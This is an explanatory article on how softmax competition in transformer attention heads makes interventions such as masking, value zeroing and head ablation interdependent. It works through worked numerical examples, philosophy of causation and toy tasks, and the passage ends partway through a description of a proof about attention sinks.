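# How competition for attention makes the causal role of a transformer's parts depend on one another

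## Attention heads, interventions and modular causal roles

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Units called attention heads pass information from one token to another by a mechanism called attention. For each token, a head divides a total attention of one among the tokens available to it, so a larger share for one token leaves less for the others.

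Researchers often claim that a particular token, link between two tokens or attention head causes a model to produce some answer, and they test the claim by changing that part and running the model again. When several parts share a fixed total of attention, changing one also changes the others, which makes it harder to tell which of them produced the effect.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

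A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, and then passes the vectors through a series of layers. A layer usually consists of several attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to the vectors it receives instead of overwriting them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each position the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one number for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next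 token.

An MLP works on one position at a time, so only attention can move information from an earlier token to a later one. A transformer with no layers can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

The heads within a layer run in parallel. The original description of the transformer slightly obscures this because it concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies them by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results. So tokens compete for attention within each head, but heads in the same layer do not compete with one another for it.

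### One head, step by step

Take one head and one query position, the token that does the attending. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at that position and $x_j$ for the vector at a key position, a token that may receive attention. The head has four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, whose entries stay the same once training ends. It multiplies the vector at the query position by $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector at each key position by $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of the two (multiply them entry by entry and add up) is the attention score:

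$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$$

Most models also divide the score by a constant, which makes no difference to the argument. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}$$

If the scores for three key positions are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each weight depends on all three scores because every exponential is part of the sum. In a language model, the sum covers only the query position and the tokens before it, because the model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their exponentials zero.

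Finally the head multiplies the vector at each key position by $W_V$ to get a value, adds the values together in proportion to their weights, and multiplies the sum by $W_O$. The result is the head's output, which it adds to the residual stream at the query position:

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

A head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is useful to it, so it has to attend to something. Trained heads often put most of their attention on the first token, which is then called an attention sink.

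### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues divide an attention head's computation into two circuits. The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head attends. The output-value (OV) circuit determines how a token affects the logits if the head attends to it. In their account, the two circuits are completely separable.

The separation between where a head attends and what it copies causes mistakes in small models. Suppose a head in a one-layer model attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", raising the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". What the head copies from "keep" does not depend on which token is attending, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors like this in their one-layer models.

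They defend treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. On the first run, they record the attention weights of every head. On the second, they use the recorded weights instead of letting the heads compute new ones. The logits on the second run are then a linear function of the tokens, so each token's contribution adds to the others. Their models had no MLPs, no layer normalization (a rescaling step) and at most two layers, so the result is cleaner than it would be in a commercial system.

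Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an attention weight is technically a function of all the possible source tokens, because softmax normalizes over them. The attending half of a head therefore treats tokens together. Once the weights are fixed, the copying half treats each token separately, so a token's effect on the output depends only on that token and its weight.

Heads in different layers also depend on one another, because a later head computes its queries, keys and values from a residual stream to which earlier heads have added their outputs. An earlier head's output changes where the later head attends if it feeds into the queries or keys, and what the later head copies if it feeds into the values. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. Altering one head may therefore also change how another head several layers later divides its attention.

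### Changing a part and watching the result

A large attention weight is an observation, and observations can mislead about causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Its reading is correlated with storms because both depend on atmospheric pressure, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. On the interventionist account of causation, which James Woodward has done much to develop, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y in a regular way.

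The word "intervention" carries a good deal of weight in that sentence. An intervention is a surgical change to X, one that can alter Y only by way of X. A drug trial can fail this test: if patients recover because taking a pill leads them to expect recovery, the act of giving the drug has reached the outcome by a route that bypasses the drug's chemistry. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock turned the idea into a list of requirements. An intervention on X with respect to Y must

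- be the only cause of X,
- not affect Y by a route that avoids X,
- not itself result from anything that affects Y by such a route, and
- leave Y's other causes at the values they had, apart from any that lie on the path from X to Y.

Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's internal quantities with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy. The paper treats a network as a causal model, a set of variables that each have a mechanism. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, and a soft intervention replaces it with a different function.

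Four interventions on attention recur in the research, and they differ in which quantity the experimenter fixes.

**Masking**, also called attention knockout, sets an attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. The token at that key position then gets no attention, and the other tokens' weights sum to one.

**Value zeroing** replaces a token's value vector with zeros and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The token keeps its share of attention but contributes nothing to the attention output.

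**Head ablation** replaces a head's entire output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its output on another input. The head's scores, weights and values then no longer affect the rest of the network.

A **frozen attention pattern** holds the attention weights at their original values while the experimenter changes something else, as in the thought experiment above.

If Y is not a linear function of its causes, the same change in one of them, X, can produce a large change in Y in one setting and almost none in another. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a causal effect relative to a background, as the difference between the value of Y when an intervention sets X to one value and when it sets X to another, given the values of the other causes. Softmax is not linear, so for an attention head the background includes the scores of all the other tokens.

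### Modular mechanisms

In a house with a thermostat and a boiler, the thermostat sends a signal when the room is cold, and the boiler burns while it receives the signal. Replacing the thermostat with one that has a different threshold changes when the boiler burns, but not the rule by which it responds to the signal.

Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, calls the parts of a mechanism modular if it is possible, at least in principle, to change how one part works without changing how the others work. His fuller condition, which *Woodward on mechanisms* (2011) reproduces, requires each generalization that describes the parts to be independently changeable and invariant under interventions, meaning that it still holds when someone manipulates the system. The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes much the same assumption in his causal models, where each equation represents one mechanism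 that a person could disrupt without disrupting any other.

A little algebra shows what modularity excludes. Suppose that two mechanisms link three quantities X, Y and Z, with U and V standing for outside influences:

$$Y = aX + U, \qquad Z = bX + cY + V$$

Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives

$$Z = dX + W, \qquad d = b + ac, \qquad W = cU + V$$

The new equation fits every observation as well as the old one did. But if someone alters the mechanism for Y so that $a$ changes, $d$ changes too, because it depends on $a$, while $b$ and $c$ stay the same. The equation $Z = dX + W$ therefore includes the workings of Y, although it appears to describe only how Z responds to X. It stops holding when the mechanism for Y changes.

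Philosophers disagree about how much modularity matters for causation. Daniel Hausman and Woodward defended it in a 1999 article while arguing for the causal Markov condition, a principle about which variables become statistically independent once their direct causes are known. Nancy Cartwright lists them among the authors who take modularity to be a universal feature of causal systems, and in *Modularity* she sets out to show that there can be causation without it. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward accepted that her comments exposed gaps in their argument and rebuilt it, though they rejected some of her criticisms. If Cartwright is right, a part of a transformer could fail to be modular and still be a cause. But it would be less safe to describe that part on its own and expect the description to hold when other parts change, as much of the work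 on attention heads does.

### Independent fixability

Modularity concerns the rules by which parts work. Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* describes a different condition, independent fixability, which concerns the values that variables can take together. A set of variables satisfies it if an intervention can set each variable to any value it can take individually, while independent interventions set the others to any of their own possible values. The set fails the condition if logic, mathematics or meaning rules out some combination of these values, but not if only the laws of nature do.

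Woodward's illustration comes from the philosopher David Lewis. One variable records whether a person says "hello" loudly, and another records whether the person says "hello" at all. Nobody can set the first to "yes" and the second to "no", so the two are not distinct enough for one to cause the other. Two variables can still be distinct enough when they influence each other. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane affects the currents through its ion channels, and the currents affect the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a device called a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at levels they chose, whatever the channels did. Other interventions can alter the channels while the clamp holds the voltage steady, so the voltage and the currents are distinct enough for each to affect the other.

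Shares of a fixed budget cannot all be set independently. A household can spend 60 percent of its budget on rent or 70 percent on food, but not both, because the shares cannot total more than 100 percent. So we cannot say how raising the rent share by ten percentage points would affect the family's health until we know which other shares would fall. Taking the ten points from food would have different effects from taking them from holidays. Woodward raises a similar worry about variables whose values can come about in many ways. He does not count such a variable as a cause if the effects of manipulating it depend on how the manipulation is carried out.

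### What one token, link or head causes

Softmax makes an attention head's weights at each token sum to one. Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is", and at the last token some head gives "France" a weight of 0.6 and divides the other 0.4 among the remaining tokens. A researcher wants to know what the link from "is" to "France" causes. If she lowers the score for "France", its weight falls and the other weights rise, so the output changes both because the value at "France" counts for less and because the values at the other tokens count for more. On Woodward and Hitchcock's requirements, this is not a clean intervention on the weight of "France", because it also changes other causes of the output. If she instead holds the other weights fixed, the weights no longer sum to one, which softmax cannot produce.

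Part of the difficulty lies in the choice of variables. Woodward (2015) argues in *The Problem of Variable Choice* that this choice can change the conclusions people draw about what causes what. "Attention to France" might mean either an attention score or an attention weight. An experimenter can set each score to any number without changing the other scores, but she cannot do that with the weights.

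The same problem affects tokens and whole heads. A token competes for attention in every head and at every query position that can attend to it, so removing it changes how attention is divided in many places at once. A head that copies "France" to the end of a sentence may copy something else when a second country appears earlier in the text, although its matrices and the word "France" are unchanged. Elhage and colleagues also note that a head may show no weight for a given function because another head attends to the same token and already performs that function.

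In softmax attention, attention to one token can rise only when attention to another falls. This leaves open what a single token, link or head causes, and whether its effect can be stated without naming the tokens that were competing.

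## What the softmax formula implies when one score changes

The softmax formula determines exactly how much every other attention weight changes when one score changes. Each head applies a separate softmax at each query position, so within a layer, changing a score affects only the attention weights of that head at that position.

Fix one head and one query position. Write $z_i$ for the attention score of key position $i$, $a_i$ for its attention weight, and $S$ for the sum that all the weights share:

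$$a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

### A small change to one score

Differentiating the formula gives the rate at which the weight of token $i$ changes as the score of token $j$ rises:

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial z_j} = a_i(\delta_{ij} - a_j)$$

$\delta_{ij}$ equals 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same position and 0 otherwise. So when token $j$'s score rises, its own weight grows at the rate $a_j(1 - a_j)$, and the weight of every other token $i$ shrinks at the rate $a_i a_j$. The losses add up to the gain. Each of the other tokens loses attention in proportion to its current weight, so one with a weight of 0.2 loses it twice as fast as one with 0.1.

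What the rest of the model receives is the head's output, the weighted average of the values. Write $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$, leaving out the matrix $W_O$, which multiplies everything alike. Then

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial z_k} = a_k (v_k - o)$$

Raising a token's score moves the head's output, a weighted average of the values, towards that token's value. If the token's value already equals the output, a small change to its score doesn't change the output, even if the token has half of the head's attention.

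### Masking a token

For a change of any size, suppose that the score of token $k$ goes up by $\Delta$. Only one term of the sum changes, and $S$ becomes $S\,(1 + a_k(e^{\Delta} - 1))$. Every other token keeps its exponential and now divides it by the new sum:

$$a_i' = \frac{a_i}{1 + a_k(e^{\Delta} - 1)} \qquad (i \neq k)$$

Masking sets the score to minus infinity, so $e^{\Delta}$ becomes zero and the factor becomes

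$$a_i' = \frac{a_i}{1 - a_k}$$

Suppose that a head can attend to only three tokens, "France", "capital" and "of", and gives them scores of 5, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | Exponential | Weight | Weight after masking "France" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5 | 148.41 | 0.976 | 0 |
| capital | 1 | 2.72 | 0.018 | 0.73 |
| of | 0 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.27 |

Masking "France" gives each of the other two tokens about 41 times as much attention as it had, though neither token's score has changed. This factor is larger when the masked token had more attention. Masking a token whose weight is 0.01 multiplies each of the other weights by only about 1.01.

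The change in the output follows from the new weights. For comparison, value zeroing simply takes away the token's own contribution:

$$\text{masking: } \; o' - o = \frac{a_k (o - v_k)}{1 - a_k} \qquad\qquad \text{value zeroing: } \; o' - o = -a_k v_k$$

The formulas can give very different results. Suppose the values in the example are single numbers for how strongly each token pushes the model towards "Paris": 2 for "France", 1 for "capital" and 0 for "of". The output is 1.97. Zeroing the value of "France" lowers it by 1.95, to almost zero. Masking "France" lowers it by only 1.24, because "capital" now has 73 percent of the attention and contributes 0.73. If the value of "capital" is 3 instead of 1, masking "France" raises the output by 0.19, while zeroing its value still lowers it by 1.95. A researcher who ran only the masking experiment in this second case would conclude that attention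 to "France" slightly hinders the answer.

Masking token $k$ has no effect on the output when $v_k$ equals the head's average, $o$, whereas value zeroing has no effect when $v_k = 0$. Masking a token whose value is zero still scales the output up by a factor of $1/(1 - a_k)$. This matters for attention sinks in language models, which usually combine a great deal of attention with a small value, according to *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

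The formulas are exact for one head whose other scores and values stay fixed. Removing the word "France" from the text is a bigger change, because the tokens after it move one position earlier and the vectors from which later layers compute their scores also change.

### What stays the same

Dividing one weight by another cancels the shared sum:

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = e^{z_i - z_j}$$

"Capital" gets 2.72 times as much attention as "of" both before and after the masking. No third token can change that ratio as long as the two scores stay the same. Luce's choice axiom, a principle from the psychology of decisions, makes the same assumption about people, so the odds that a customer picks tea over coffee should not depend on whether the café also sells juice.

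The ratio is therefore a natural candidate for describing a head without reference to the rest of the input, but the head's output depends on the weights themselves. The masking leaves the ratio between "capital" and "of" unchanged while raising their combined share of the attention from 2.4 percent to 100 percent.

Adding a constant to every score also leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same number, which then cancels. Scores of 105, 101 and 100 give the same weights as 5, 1 and 0, so a score is high or low only relative to the others.

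Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, removes this ambiguity by subtracting from each score the average score at that query position, which turns the example's 5, 1 and 0 into 3, −1 and −2. Lee points out that a query with a large norm produces high scores with all the keys, including irrelevant ones, and the subtraction removes this shared baseline. The resulting row-centred scores always sum to zero, and softmax gives the same weights from them as from the originals. They can also be recovered from the weights by taking each weight's logarithm and subtracting the average logarithm. In one head of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model, reading 256 tokens of Dickens, Lee found an average row-centred score of about 6.1 for the first token and 1.5 for the attending token itself. A gap of 4.6 corresponds to about a hundred times as much attention.

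An intervention cannot change one row-centred score alone. If the score of "France" is raised from 5 to 8, the row-centred scores go from 3, −1 and −2 to 5, −2 and −3. Those of "capital" and "of" fall although their original scores have not changed. The row-centred scores therefore lack what Woodward calls independent fixability, as do the weights. The original scores have it, but infinitely many sets of them produce the same weights.

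### A token of zeros still takes attention

One might expect a token that contains no information to stay out of the competition. Suppose that its key and value are both vectors of zeros. Its dot product with any query is zero, so its score is zero, and $e^0$ is 1. Gong (2026), in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*, spells out the consequence. The new token adds 1 to the sum, and every existing weight shrinks:

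$$a_i' = a_i \cdot \frac{S}{S + 1}$$

This is the masking formula in reverse. The empty token gets a weight of $1/(S+1)$, and the other weights scale down so that the total is still 1. The empty token adds nothing to the output directly, but it reduces what every other token contributes.

A token with a score of 0 still gets attention, and how much it gets depends on the other tokens' scores. In the example, the word "of" has a score of 0, as an empty token would. Such a token would get 0.7 percent of the attention next to "France" and "capital", and 27 percent next to "capital" alone. If the only other tokens had scores of −2 and −3, it would get 84 percent. Only a score of minus infinity removes a token from the softmax sum.

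A query of zeros does not produce an output of zeros either. As Gong notes, it gives every visible token the same score, so the head returns the plain average of their values. To make a vector of zeros have no effect, Gong multiplies each token's exponential by a coefficient that is zero for such a vector and close to one for a vector with a large norm. The coefficient has to be applied in the softmax denominator too, because otherwise the empty token would still reduce the other tokens' weights.

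### The number of competitors

The sum also grows when there are simply more tokens in it. Take a token whose score is 5 points above each of $n$ competitors with equal scores. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n}$$

A token whose score is 5 points higher than each competitor's gets 0.94 of the attention when there are 10 competitors, 0.60 when there are 100, and 0.13 when there are 1,000. The head's matrices, the token and its lead are the same in all three cases. To keep 0.94 of the attention among 1,000 competitors, the token would need a lead of 9.6 points, because each tenfold increase in the number of competitors requires another 2.3 points.

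Each of those 1,000 competitors has a weight of less than 0.001, so masking one raises the leading token's weight by only about a tenth of a percent of its value. Masking 990 of them raises it from 0.13 to 0.94. An experiment that masked the competitors one at a time would miss this combined effect.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a general version of this. If the difference between the highest and lowest score never exceeds some number $D$, then with $n$ tokens every weight satisfies

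$$\frac{e^{-D}}{n} \le a_i \le \frac{e^{D}}{n}$$

As $n$ grows, the upper limit falls towards zero, so no token can keep a large share. The paper then shows that a transformer's scores do stay within a fixed range. A model's vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter it lie in a bounded region. MLPs are continuous functions and attention takes weighted averages, so the vectors remain bounded after each layer, however long the text becomes. Every weight in every head therefore falls below any given positive threshold once the text is long enough. The theorem covers transformers that attend to the whole input through softmax and contain no discontinuous parts.

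How soon this happens depends on $D$. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores in two of Google's open models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average across heads was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. By the formula, a head with a spread of 5.69 can give no token more than about 7 percent of its attention on an input of that length. The largest spreads, however, were 14.78 in Gemma 2B and 32.74 in Gemma 7B. The theorem allows a head with a spread of 14.78 to put nearly all its attention on one token among hundreds of thousands. It therefore rules out a head that stays sharp at every length, but it doesn't establish that heads blur on the inputs people actually use.

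Attention did spread out in their own trained example, a model with a single attention head that learned to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. When they gave it larger sets, accuracy fell from 98.6 percent with 16 items to 89.7 percent with 128, 53.8 percent with 1,024 and 12.4 percent with 16,384. The spreading of attention is probably only part of the reason, because with more items there is also more chance that a wrong one gets the highest score. A correction that sharpened the softmax without retraining raised accuracy at 1,024 items to 57.7 percent.

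### Why the effects of several deletions do not add

Suppose that an experimenter masks a set of tokens $K$ whose weights total $a_K$. The output moves by

$$o' - o = \frac{\sum_{k \in K} a_k (o - v_k)}{1 - a_K}$$

The numerator is a sum with one term for each token, but the denominator depends on the tokens' combined weight. The effect of masking two tokens together is therefore generally different from the sum of their separate effects.

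Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example in which the difference between masking two tokens separately and masking them together is as large as it can be. The two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, and a third token has a weight of 0 and a value of 0. Masking either of the first two leaves the output at 1, because the other takes over its attention. Masking both lowers the output to 0. Finite scores cannot give the third token a weight of exactly 0, but the result hardly changes. Scores of 5, 5 and 0 give weights of 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. Masking one of the first two tokens then lowers the output by 0.003, and masking both lowers it by 0.997, about 150 times the sum of the two separate effects.

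This has been compared to Judea Pearl's firing squad example, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have killed him. If only one soldier at a time is held back, the prisoner still dies, so neither soldier appears to have caused the death.

The same thing happens to derivatives. Using the fact that the weights sum to one, the derivative of the output can be rewritten as a series of comparisons, which is the form Edin and colleagues use:

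$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial z_k} = a_k \sum_{i \neq k} a_i (v_k - v_i)$$

Each term pairs token $k$ with one competitor. If all the tokens with substantial weights have similar values, every term is close to zero, because raising the score moves attention between tokens that contribute nearly the same thing.

Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, although the compensation takes place entirely inside one softmax, without later parts of the network. To find it in real language models, they took the most important one percent of attention weights and kept the cases in which at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects on the output. Every input contained such cases, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and the data. Masking the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of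 masking each one separately. Because they had selected the cases in which the algebra predicts this, the experiment shows that the pattern is common in trained models, but not what share of important attention links it affects.

Their remedy is a modified derivative that approximates the effect of changing several scores at once. They write that the choice between this joint effect and the individual effect depends on the causal question, and that one should estimate the individual effect if an intervention would change only one score.

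Many methods for explaining a model's answer give each word a number and treat the answer as the sum of those numbers. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a transformer without information about word positions cannot compute its answer as such a sum, apart from trivial cases such as an answer that depends only on the first token. Their argument uses a repeated word. Whether a review consists of "perfect" once, twice or ten times, the weighted average is the same, because all the values are identical and the weights sum to one. An additive model would have to raise its answer with every repetition.

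In principle, practical transformers could use their position information to work out the length of the input and undo the averaging. To test whether they learn to do this, Leemann and colleagues trained the transformers BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial data in which the right answer was a sum of word weights. When given the word "perfect" repeated different numbers of times, the models produced nearly constant answers, and extra layers did not help. Simple networks without attention learned the sum well.

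Leemann and colleagues propose two scores per token instead of one. The importance score enters a softmax, and the value score is what the token contributes once it has attention. When they removed up to ten random words from a text, this model predicted the transformer's new answer with up to 70 percent less error than the next best method. But competition matters again when tokens are put in a single ranking. Leemann and colleagues rank them by value times the exponential of importance, which is proportional to $a_k v_k$, the size of the value-zeroing effect. Differentiating their formula for gradually removing a token gives $a_k(v_k - F)$, where $F$ is the model's current output. This is the masking effect for a small removal, and it can rank tokens differently.

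### Saturated heads

Hold every score but one fixed, and a token's weight depends on its own score along an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

$$a_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_k - L)}}, \qquad L = \log \sum_{j \neq k} e^{z_j}$$

The competing scores affect the token's weight only through $L$, the score at which the token would get exactly half of the attention. The curve is steep near $L$ and flat far above or below it. A head is saturated when its weights lie on the flat parts.

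In the three-token example, $L$ for "France" is 1.31 and its score is 5, well into the upper flat part of the curve. Lowering the score by one point takes the weight from 0.976 to 0.936. If the slope stayed at its starting value, a five-point drop would lower the weight by 0.12. It actually lowers the weight by 0.76, because the score passes through the steep part of the curve. Masking the token changes the output by the size of the output's slope with respect to the score, divided by $1 - a_k$, which here makes the change 41 times as large as the slope. So the more a token dominates a head, the more a small change to its score underestimates the effect of removing it.

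This makes a common shortcut less accurate. Rerunning a large model once for every part takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use derivatives to estimate what each rerun would show. *AtP* (2024) compared such estimates with actual reruns and found that many parts with real effects, especially queries and keys, had estimates near zero. The paper corrects this by computing the true change in the attention weights for each altered query or key and using the derivative only for the steps after the softmax.

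Tokens that get almost no attention are at the other end of the curve. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a token with a small weight $\alpha$ gets a large one only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For "of", with a weight of 0.0066, that is about 5 points, which would bring it level with "France".

Tiny attention weights are normal. *LASER* (2024) reports that during the training of a language model with 2.2 billion parameters, about 80 percent of attention weights were below 0.001 and about 20 percent were below one in ten million. This is partly due to the number of tokens, since the average weight is below 0.001 on any input of more than 1,000 tokens. But a weight of one in ten million is far below any such average. By the rule of thumb, the token's score would have to rise by about 16 points before the head gave it much attention, and a small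 change to that score would have no measurable effect on the output.

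## Constructed tasks and proofs

If the scores in a head are far enough apart, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the attention, and the other tokens get it only when that token is missing. A head can therefore implement an if-else rule. Such rules are easy to check by hand in small constructed tasks, and a recent proof shows that one kind of task forces a model to attend to a token from which it copies nothing.

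### One token that switches off another

Suppose a model must predict the last letter of each of four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, when it reaches Q. The correct letter is T if the string starts with AC or BD, and F if it starts with AD or BC. Neither of the first two letters helps on its own, because A, B, C and D each appear in one string that ends in T and one that ends in F.

A single layer with two heads and no MLP can solve this. The table gives the score that each token gets from Q, and the letter whose logit the head raises if it attends to that token.

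| Token | Head 1: score | Head 1: raises | Head 2: score | Head 2: raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

On the string that begins ACQ, C scores far higher than A and Q in head 1, so C gets practically all the attention and the head raises T. In head 2, A scores far higher than C, so A gets all the attention and the head adds nothing. The model correctly predicts T. On BCQ the heads switch roles. B gets all of head 1's attention, while head 2 attends to C and raises F.

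Much smaller scores also work. With 5 and −5 in place of 100,000 and −100,000, head 1 gives C a weight of 0.987 after A and 0.0067 after B. That is a 147-fold difference, although C's score and value are the same in both strings.

Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer models without MLPs as collections of bigrams and skip-trigrams. A bigram is a rule about which token follows the current one, and a skip-trigram also takes account of one earlier token, as in "keep … in mind". If a model only added such rules together, each earlier letter would make a fixed contribution to the answer. Write $f(A)$ for how much an A favours T over F when the current token is Q, and $g$ for the contribution of Q itself. The four strings then require

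$$f(A)+f(C)+g>0, \qquad f(B)+f(D)+g>0$$
$$f(A)+f(D)+g<0, \qquad f(B)+f(C)+g<0$$

Adding the two inequalities in the top line shows that $f(A)+f(B)+f(C)+f(D)+2g$ is positive, but adding the two in the bottom line shows that the same sum is negative. So no set of separate token-to-token rules can complete all four strings.

Rules about pairs of earlier tokens would solve this task. For any fixed rule length, however, there are similar tasks that rules of that length cannot solve but a one-layer model with enough heads can, because every visible token enters the softmax sum.

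B matters in head 1 only because it keeps the head's attention away from C. The head copies nothing from B, so zeroing B's value on the string BCQ changes nothing, which makes B's role easy to misjudge. Masking B in that head instead makes the head attend to C and raise T, which cancels the F from head 2 and leaves the model favoring neither answer. Someone reading the head's matrices one token at a time would find the rule "C raises T" and could miss that it does not apply when B is present. Researchers disagree about how much this limits what one can learn from a model's weights alone.

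A language model could use the same device on a larger scale. For example, a head might attend to the nouns in a news article and raise the logits of related nouns. In a Python file, it could avoid affecting the output by attending strongly to Python keywords and copying nothing from them.

### A trained model that ranks tokens

The four-string example uses scores chosen by hand. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a LessWrong post, describes what a model learned when it had to combine two earlier tokens. Its inputs are sequences of integers from 0 to 11. The numbers 1 to 4 are signals, the numbers 5 to 11 are filler, and a 0 at the end marks where the model answers. Each sequence contains two signals, possibly the same one twice, and the model must name which of the ten possible pairs appears. The model has one layer, two heads and no MLP, and it reached perfect accuracy.

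Each head learned a strict ranking of the signals. H0 attends to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. H1 has the reverse ranking (1, 4, 3, 2). Because the rankings are opposite, the two heads together always attend to both signals.

The rankings also shape what each head writes. H0 attends to a 3 only when the sequence contains no 2, so when it attends to a 3 it can leave out the pair 2-3. In outline, the heads raise these pairs:

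| Signal attended to | Pairs H0 raises | Pairs H1 raises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-1 | 1-1, 1-2, 1-3, 1-4 |
| 2 | 1-2, 2-2, 2-3, 2-4 | 2-2 |
| 3 | 1-3, 3-3, 3-4 | 2-3, 3-3 |
| 4 | 1-4, 4-4 | 2-4, 3-4, 4-4 |

On a sequence with a 3 and a 4, H0 attends to the 3 and raises 1-3, 3-3 and 3-4. H1 attends to the 4 and raises 2-4, 3-4 and 4-4. Only the correct pair, 3-4, is raised by both heads. The same holds for the other nine pairs. The trained heads matched the table only approximately, and H0 in particular gave small boosts to some unrelated pairs.

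If an experimenter uses masking to stop H0 from attending to the 3, H0 attends to the 4 instead and raises 1-4 and 4-4. Together with H1's output, this gives 4-4 the most support, so by the rules in the table the model would now answer 4-4. But H0's output for a 4 is right only if the sequence contains no 2 and no 3, and the 3 is still there. H1 would have attended to the 3 if there had been no 4. Zeroing the value of the 3 in H0 has a milder effect, because H0 then adds nothing and H1 leaves the model undecided among its three pairs.

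A comment under the post objected that the task does not need a ranking. A single head can attend equally to both signals and boost every pair that contains the signal it copies from, with a slightly larger boost for the pair that contains that signal twice. On a sequence with a 3 and a 4, the pair 3-4 gets a boost from both tokens, which gives it the largest total. This works if the head's internal vectors have at least four dimensions. One of the post's writers agreed and said that they had found this solution on paper before training anything. Two-headed models still tended to learn the ranking, even when each head had enough dimensions for the simpler method.

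The other objection was to the word "superposition", which usually means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The commenter argued that the heads in this model have too few dimensions, so each one does about half of a single job. The writer conceded this too and had become "a lot less impressed" with the work. The post warns that its analysis was not exhaustive. With fewer than three dimensions per head, some models learned another scheme that was much harder to interpret, in which both heads attended to the same tokens to different degrees.

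The objections weaken the claim that the task requires ranked tokens. They don't undermine the observations that ordinary training produced such a ranking and that each head's output for one token then depended on which other tokens were absent.

### Why a head that must do nothing needs a sink

Almost every text given to a language model starts with the same special token, the beginning-of-sequence token. It carries no information about the text, but because it is always present, a head can give it a fixed score that other tokens compete against. Suppose a head attends only to that token and to copies of some word. If the opening token has a score of 0 and the word a score of 10, one copy of the word already gets 0.99995 of the attention, so further copies make almost no difference. If the opening token has a score of 5 and the word a score of 0, one copy gets 0.0067 of the attention, two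 copies get 0.0133 and ten copies get 0.063, so the head roughly counts the copies.

A head can also use the opening token to switch itself off. Its attention weights sum to one, so to write nothing it must attend to tokens whose values are zero or cancel out. If it sometimes uses the values of ordinary words, it cannot set them to zero permanently, so the simplest option is to attend to a token it never has to copy from, such as the opening token.

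*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) formalizes this intuition as a theorem about a constructed task. The task imitates heads in large language models that become active at a particular kind of trigger token, such as an apostrophe, and otherwise attend to the opening token. Each token is a list of at least five numbers. Three of them mark whether it is the opening token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The rest are its content, which is all zeros for the opening token and drawn independently from a continuous distribution for the others. Each sequence contains one trigger at a random position.

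At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the opening token. At every other position it must output a vector of zeros, a no-op. Ran-Milo measures a model by its largest error across all positions and inputs.

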